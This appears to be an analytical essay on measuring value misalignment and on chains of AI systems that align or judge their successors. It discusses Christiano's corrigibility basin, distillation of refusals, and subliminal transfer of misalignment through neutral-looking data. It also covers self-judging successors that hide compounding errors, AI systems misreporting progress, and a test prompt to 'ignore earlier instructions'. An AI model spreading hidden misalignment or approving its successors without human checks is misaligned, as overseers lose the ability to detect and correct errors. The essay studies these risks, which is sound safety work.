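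The first measure was the Spearman coefficient. The second was Jensen-Shannon divergence, which turns both sets of scores into shares $P$ and $Q$ that add up to 1 and compares each with their average $M$:

$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is zero when the shares are identical. The third measure was top-k overlap, the number of values in both top groups divided by the number in at least one of them.

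Two examples show how these measures differ. Suppose a person gives three values shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the advice gives them 36%, 33% and 31%. The order is the same, so the Spearman coefficient is 1 and the top value matches, but the divergence is 0.064 (with natural logarithms) because the advice gives the person's main concern barely more weight than the rest. Now suppose the person's shares are 36%, 33% and 31%, and the advice swaps the first two. The coefficient falls to 0.5 and the top-1 overlap to zero, but the divergence is only 0.0007. The divergence is the better guide in this second case because the person considers the two swapped values almost equally important.

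The table shows some of the results for a Llama model. Top-k prompting tells the model only which relevant values the person ranks high and low, while full-profile prompting describes all 19 values. Activation steering shifts the model's internal activations toward the chosen values, and LoRA trains small add-ons to the model for each value.

| Method | Spearman (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) | Top-1 overlap (higher is better) |
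| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA and top-k prompting | 0.522 | 0.126 | 0.412 |
| Top-k prompting | 0.372 | 0.141 | 0.348 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.322 |
| Full-profile prompting | 0.292 | 0.152 | 0.337 |
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.224 |

The same methods rank best and worst on all three measures, but the measures rank activation steering and full-profile prompting differently. Steering reproduced the overall order of a person's values better, the two were nearly equal on divergence, and full-profile prompting matched the person's top value slightly more often. The Spearman coefficient alone would not have shown that steering was worse at matching the top value. The gap of 0.015 is small, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's planned significance tests don't cover this pair.

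Divergence added little for the Llama model because it put all eight methods in the same order as the Spearman coefficient. It was more useful for Qwen3-8B, where adding activation steering to top-k prompting barely changed the coefficient (from 0.541 to 0.543) but raised the divergence from 0.128 to 0.133. All these figures are based on the language model's ratings, which are rough and had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings of the same advice.

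The magnitudes in the divergence describe how much a person cares about each value in general, which can differ from how much is at stake in a particular decision. In one of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's scenarios, someone who coordinates medication deliveries for three older neighbours is considering a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. For a user who puts achievement first, every method that used the value profile recommended the residency. That advice would score equally well on all three measures whether a missed delivery caused a minor inconvenience or a death.

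## A sequence of AI systems that each align the next

Each case so far compares one AI with one standard. But AI developers increasingly use AI systems to train other AI systems, and a sequence of them could pass an error on, enlarge it or remove it. In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect errors to shrink. He argued that corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to help its overseers correct it, has a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide range of starting points from which an AI moves towards the target.

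*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's observation that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. If an agent has inherited a distorted version of the overseer's preferences, its successors will probably keep the distortion or add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even where its own differ. It may know the overseer's preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve.

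*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* similarly claims that AI systems that learn what people value should converge on full alignment if they start close enough to it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* applies the idea to AI systems that people trust with nearly all the work of building their successors. These systems need not be perfectly aligned at first, but they must be wise and competent enough to make the next generation better, in work that people can't easily check. The essay's author is fairly confident that something like this basin of attraction exists, and worries more that it may be very hard to reach.

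### Contraction

The mathematical form of this hope is contraction. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the values of the AI in generation $t$ and the person's values. The sequence contracts if there is a number $\eta$ below one such that, at every step,

$$d_{t+1} \leq \eta\, d_t, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d_t \leq \eta^t d_0$$

If $\eta$ is one half, ten generations reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

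Mathematicians usually call a process a contraction if it always brings any two points closer by such a factor. Such a process has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from any start, by the standard lemma, which *Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows* (2026) states for a different purpose. The lemma doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is a good one, so a training process could make AIs more alike in each generation while leading them all to the same wrong values. The inequality above avoids this problem because it measures the distance to the person's values directly.

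### Shrinking by one distance and growing by another

Whether a sequence contracts depends on which distance is used. Suppose, in the constructed five-outcome example, that the first AI has error 1 (the top four reversed) and its successor has error 2 (D and E swapped). The Kendall distance, which counts swaps, falls from 6 to 1, while the gap-weighted distance, which weights swaps by their stakes, rises from 10 to 97. In a trial with all five outcomes available, the successor would look better, since regret falls from 3 to 0.

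The same thing can happen even if every generation at least halves the number of swaps. The sequence in the table is also constructed.

| Generation | AI's ordering | Kendall distance | Gap-weighted distance | Largest loss on any menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | D, C, B, A, E | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | A, E, B, C, D | 3 | 294 | 99 |
| 3 | A, B, C, E, D | 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

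The Kendall distance $K$ and the gap-weighted distance $G$ reach zero together because of the earlier inequality $mK \leq G \leq MK$. With finitely many outcomes and no ties, the smallest gap $m$ and the largest gap $M$ are both positive. The right-hand inequality then implies that $G$ goes to zero whenever $K$ does, and the left-hand inequality implies the converse.

The guarantee along the way is much weaker. If the Kendall distance contracts by $\eta$, then

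$$G_t \;\leq\; M K_t \;\leq\; M\eta^t K_0 \;\leq\; \frac{M}{m}\,\eta^t\, G_0$$

With 500 evenly spaced outcomes, the ratio $M/m$ is 499. If each generation then halves the number of swaps, it takes nine generations before the inequality guarantees that the AI is any closer by gap-weighted distance than it was at the start. If each generation removes a tenth of the swaps, it takes 59. (The constants that make STARC metrics equivalent to one another allow the same kind of delay.)

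If people give the AI in generation 2 control of something important, it may cause a catastrophe that generation 4 would have avoided. Generation 4 may then never exist, even if the sequence would have converged in the limit. Later systems may also be able to bring about outcomes that earlier ones could not. This would lengthen the list of outcomes and might widen the largest gap, which would increase the ratio.

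Redwood Research adds that correction takes effort that could otherwise go into making AI systems more capable. Staying in the basin might take negligible effort, or ten times as much as the capability work. The essay's guess is nonetheless that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as a month.

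Christiano's argument favours a stakes-weighted distance, at least implicitly. An overseer who wants the approximation to improve wants the more harmful errors fixed first. A corrigible AI would correct error 2 before error 1, but only if it knew that E is a catastrophe. An AI that wrongly believes E is worth 96 might sincerely report progress after putting A to D in order and leaving E above D.

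*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about repeated engineering. People test a design, understand the problems they find, and fix them. They need a corrigible AI because another kind might interfere. On this description, an error shrinks only if a test exposes it. Tests of ordinary choices would expose error 1 quickly and might never expose error 2.

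### Errors that each generation adds

Training a successor can also create errors that its predecessor didn't have. Suppose each generation halves the number of swaps it inherits and then adds one:

$$K_{t+1} \leq \tfrac{1}{2}K_t + 1$$

If the first AI has six swaps, its next three successors have at most 4, 3 and 2, and every later generation can have up to two. These may not be the same two swaps each time, because each generation may correct old swaps and add new ones. In general, if each step multiplies the distance by $\eta$ and adds $c$, the bound settles at $c/(1-\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.9$ and one new swap per generation, it settles at ten, which is the total number of pairs in the five-outcome list, so the bound rules out no ordering.

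Two persistent swaps can have a gap-weighted distance of anything from 2 to 195. A hypothetical AI that ranks the outcomes B, A, D, C, E has swapped two pairs of near equals, and it never loses more than one point. Another hypothetical AI, which ranks them A, B, E, C, D, has also made two swaps, but with gaps of 98 and 97. If A and B are unavailable, it picks E, the catastrophe, over C. To bound the lasting harm, a developer has to know the gap-weighted size of the fresh errors as well as their number.

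Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, derive a more detailed model of persistent errors. It concerns distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher and may then teach a student of its own. Let $R$ be the probability that a model answers an ordinary request and $S$ the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. Du and colleagues combine these into a measure of how well the model tells the two apart, written here as $H$:

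$$H = \log\frac{R}{1-R} + \log\frac{S}{1-S}$$

A smaller student starts with a fraction $a$ less of this ability than its teacher has. Learning from the teacher restores some of it, with a strength $\gamma$ that the model assumes to be small. For students with no general leaning towards answering or refusing, the equation reduces to

$$\frac{dH}{dl} = -aH + 4\gamma\tanh\frac{H}{4}$$

where $l$ is the number of generations. If $a$ exceeds $\gamma$, the ability dies out. If $\gamma$ exceeds $a$, it settles at a stable level. When students lean strongly towards answering or refusing, there is also a range in which the ability survives only if the original teacher had enough of it, which is a basin of attraction in the literal sense. The equation is symmetric, so a teacher that answers hazardous requests and refuses ordinary ones can pass that on just as reliably.

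Stability doesn't rule out errors. In a constructed case where $a$ is half of $\gamma$, $H$ settles at about 7.7, and a model that is equally good at both tasks still answers about 2% of hazardous requests in every later generation. Du and colleagues put all hazards in one class, so $H$ would be the same whether that 2% were requests for somebody's phone number or for help with a weapon. Their trade-off between $R$ and $S$ fitted data from an earlier experiment on refusals well, but their account of many generations is still a prediction.

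### When each system judges its own successor

A developer may let each AI decide whether its successor is good enough. Suppose, in another constructed example, that system 1 has the correct values and rates A, B and C at 100, 99 and 0. System 2 rates B, C and A at 100, 99 and 0, and system 3 likes C best. Let $x_i$ be system $i$'s favourite outcome and $u_i$ its utilities, and let each system measure what it would lose if another system made the choice:

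$$L(i,j) = u_i(x_i) - u_i(x_j)$$

System 2 picks B, so system 1 loses only 1 point by its own standard and approves. System 3 picks C, which system 2 rates at 99, so system 2 also loses 1 point and also approves. But C is worth 0 to system 1. The total loss is 100, although the two steps appeared to cost 1 each:

$$L(1,3) = 100 \;>\; L(1,2) + L(2,3) = 2$$

Own-utility regret therefore breaks the triangle inequality, and a limit on the loss at each step doesn't limit the loss over the sequence. This happens because each step's loss is measured by a different system's utilities. By system 1's utilities, replacing B with C loses 99, which adds to the first step's loss of 1 to give the full 100.

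A worst-case comparison over all pairs would have revealed the problem at the first step. System 2 chooses B when all three outcomes are available, which doesn't show how it ranks A and C. If only A and C were available, it would choose C, which system 1 would count as a loss of 100. System 2 already preferred C to A, and system 3 merely acts on that preference. The gap-weighted distance would also have revealed the problem, at 101 out of a possible 200.

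Checking every pair doesn't always work, because it compares only the order. Suppose system 1 rates A, B and C at 100, 1 and 0, while system 2 rates them at 100, 99 and 0. They agree on every pair. If system 3 then puts B first, the loss is 1 by system 2's utilities but 99 by system 1's. To detect the difference between systems 1 and 2 at the first step, the comparison must include gambles. System 2 would take B over a gamble with a 98% chance of A and a 2% chance of C, and that choice loses 97 by system 1's utilities. STARC bounds the worst case over all policies, which covers this kind of error because a policy can amount to a gamble.

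*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists evaluator drift, a change in the criteria for judging updates, among the risks of self-improving AI systems. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, they may reinforce its blind spots. Christiano's corrigible agent avoids this drift in principle, because every generation refers back to the same overseer. But the overseer may be unable to judge the work of later generations, which is when it will be most tempting to let the previous AI judge it instead.

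### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Experiments show that models transmit values to other models, sometimes through data that appear unrelated to those values. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

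That paper's title attributes the effect to training with LoRA add-ons. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect doesn't require LoRA. The teacher and student also don't have to share their initial weights, training data, size or architecture. But the effect is most consistent when both come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

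*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up misalignment from a teacher model that only scores text the student has written. The teacher largely determined which tasks and subjects the misalignment appeared in, and the data determined how much of it the student acquired.

Few of these experiments continue past one generation. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, ran two rounds. A neutral student model wrote number sequences, and a judge model instructed to love one of three animals chose between them. Training on those choices shifted the student's favourite animal. In the second round, the overall effect grew for all three animals with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the chosen answers alone, and shrank for all three with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on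 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Two rounds are too few to estimate a contraction factor, and a preference for one animal over another has no stakes by which to weight a distance.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses survey questions on which two groups of Americans mostly disagree, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. Of a model's answers that match either group's majority, the agreement score is the share that match the first group's. A score of 0.5 means that the model matches each group's majority equally often.

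In one experiment, eleven versions of a Llama model were trained to have scores from 0.00 to 0.99 for agreement with Democrats, and then trained further to bring each score back to 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of opinions worked for all eleven. DPO on a balanced set left them close to where they had started, and the more extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach 0.5. Some training sequences that included a reinforcement-learning stage could not restore the balance with any mixture of opinions. The contraction factor, meaning the fraction of the original distance from 0.5 that remained after training on balanced data, was near zero for supervised fine-tuning and near one for DPO.

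Models with similar scores could also react differently to the next intervention. One prompt told models that were neutral after two stages to ignore earlier instructions and give the other side's answer. Those that had also been neutral after the first stage switched 58% of the relevant answers, while those that had leaned Republican after the first stage switched only 7%. A contraction factor measured on one model may therefore not apply to another at the same distance.

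Liu and colleagues then had teacher models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, covering common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic. Students trained on those answers picked up some of their teacher's political, educational or religious leaning in every combination of dataset, student model and training method. This is good evidence that values can pass to a successor through apparently neutral work.

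The agreement score counts every question equally. A model that matched Democrats on the 100 most consequential questions and Republicans on the other 100 would score 0.5 and appear perfectly balanced. These results don't show whether the errors that remain after transmission have minor or serious consequences.

An index can have unequal weights without accounting for stakes. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index for AI systems that repeatedly revise their own work. The index weights changes in meaning at 0.38, in the distribution of outputs at 0.29, in structure at 0.21 and in vocabulary at 0.12. The weights apply to kinds of change, so two changes of the same kind and size count equally even if one alters a greeting and the other a drug dose.

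### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a more direct test of whether AI systems can align other AI systems, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for small open models to address ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

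Each benchmark result is the share of the gap a method closes between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method on deception closed 85% of the gap, and human researchers closed 20%. The 28 researchers, unlike the agents, couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Closing 85% of the gap gives a contraction factor of about 0.15 for one step, using the distance that the benchmarks define.

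That distance mostly counts failures. Suppose a model fails in 100 test cases, of which 99 have stakes of 1 point each and one has stakes of 1,000. A method that fixes 85 of the low-stakes failures leaves 15 of the 100, a factor of 0.15, but the total stakes of the remaining failures fall only from 1,099 to 1,014, a factor of 0.92. These numbers are made up, but an automated researcher trying to fix as many failures as possible has no reason to start with the one that has the highest stakes.

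Chen and colleagues did guard against uneven progress by combining the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. The geometric mean gives more weight to the benchmark with the least progress, whether or not that benchmark has the most at stake.

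They also tested the best methods with Petri, a program in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The methods reduced almost every kind of bad behaviour. Petri's scores reflect severity to some extent, since a partial lapse scores lower than a complete one. But for harmful requests, the scale measures how much usable help the model gives, so full instructions for a petty fraud and for a deadly poison could both score 10.

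In the experiment closest to Christiano's sequence, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65% on the Petri audits. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% may be slightly too high, because the experiment used the same kind of audit to select the best solution and to score it.

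Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, since fixing one can aggravate another. That rule would prevent an exchange like that of error 1 for error 2 if the two errors belonged to different categories and the audits could detect both. It would not prevent an exchange within a category, where a few grave lapses could replace many mild ones without lowering the score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive later reinforcement learning on other tasks, which might add new errors.
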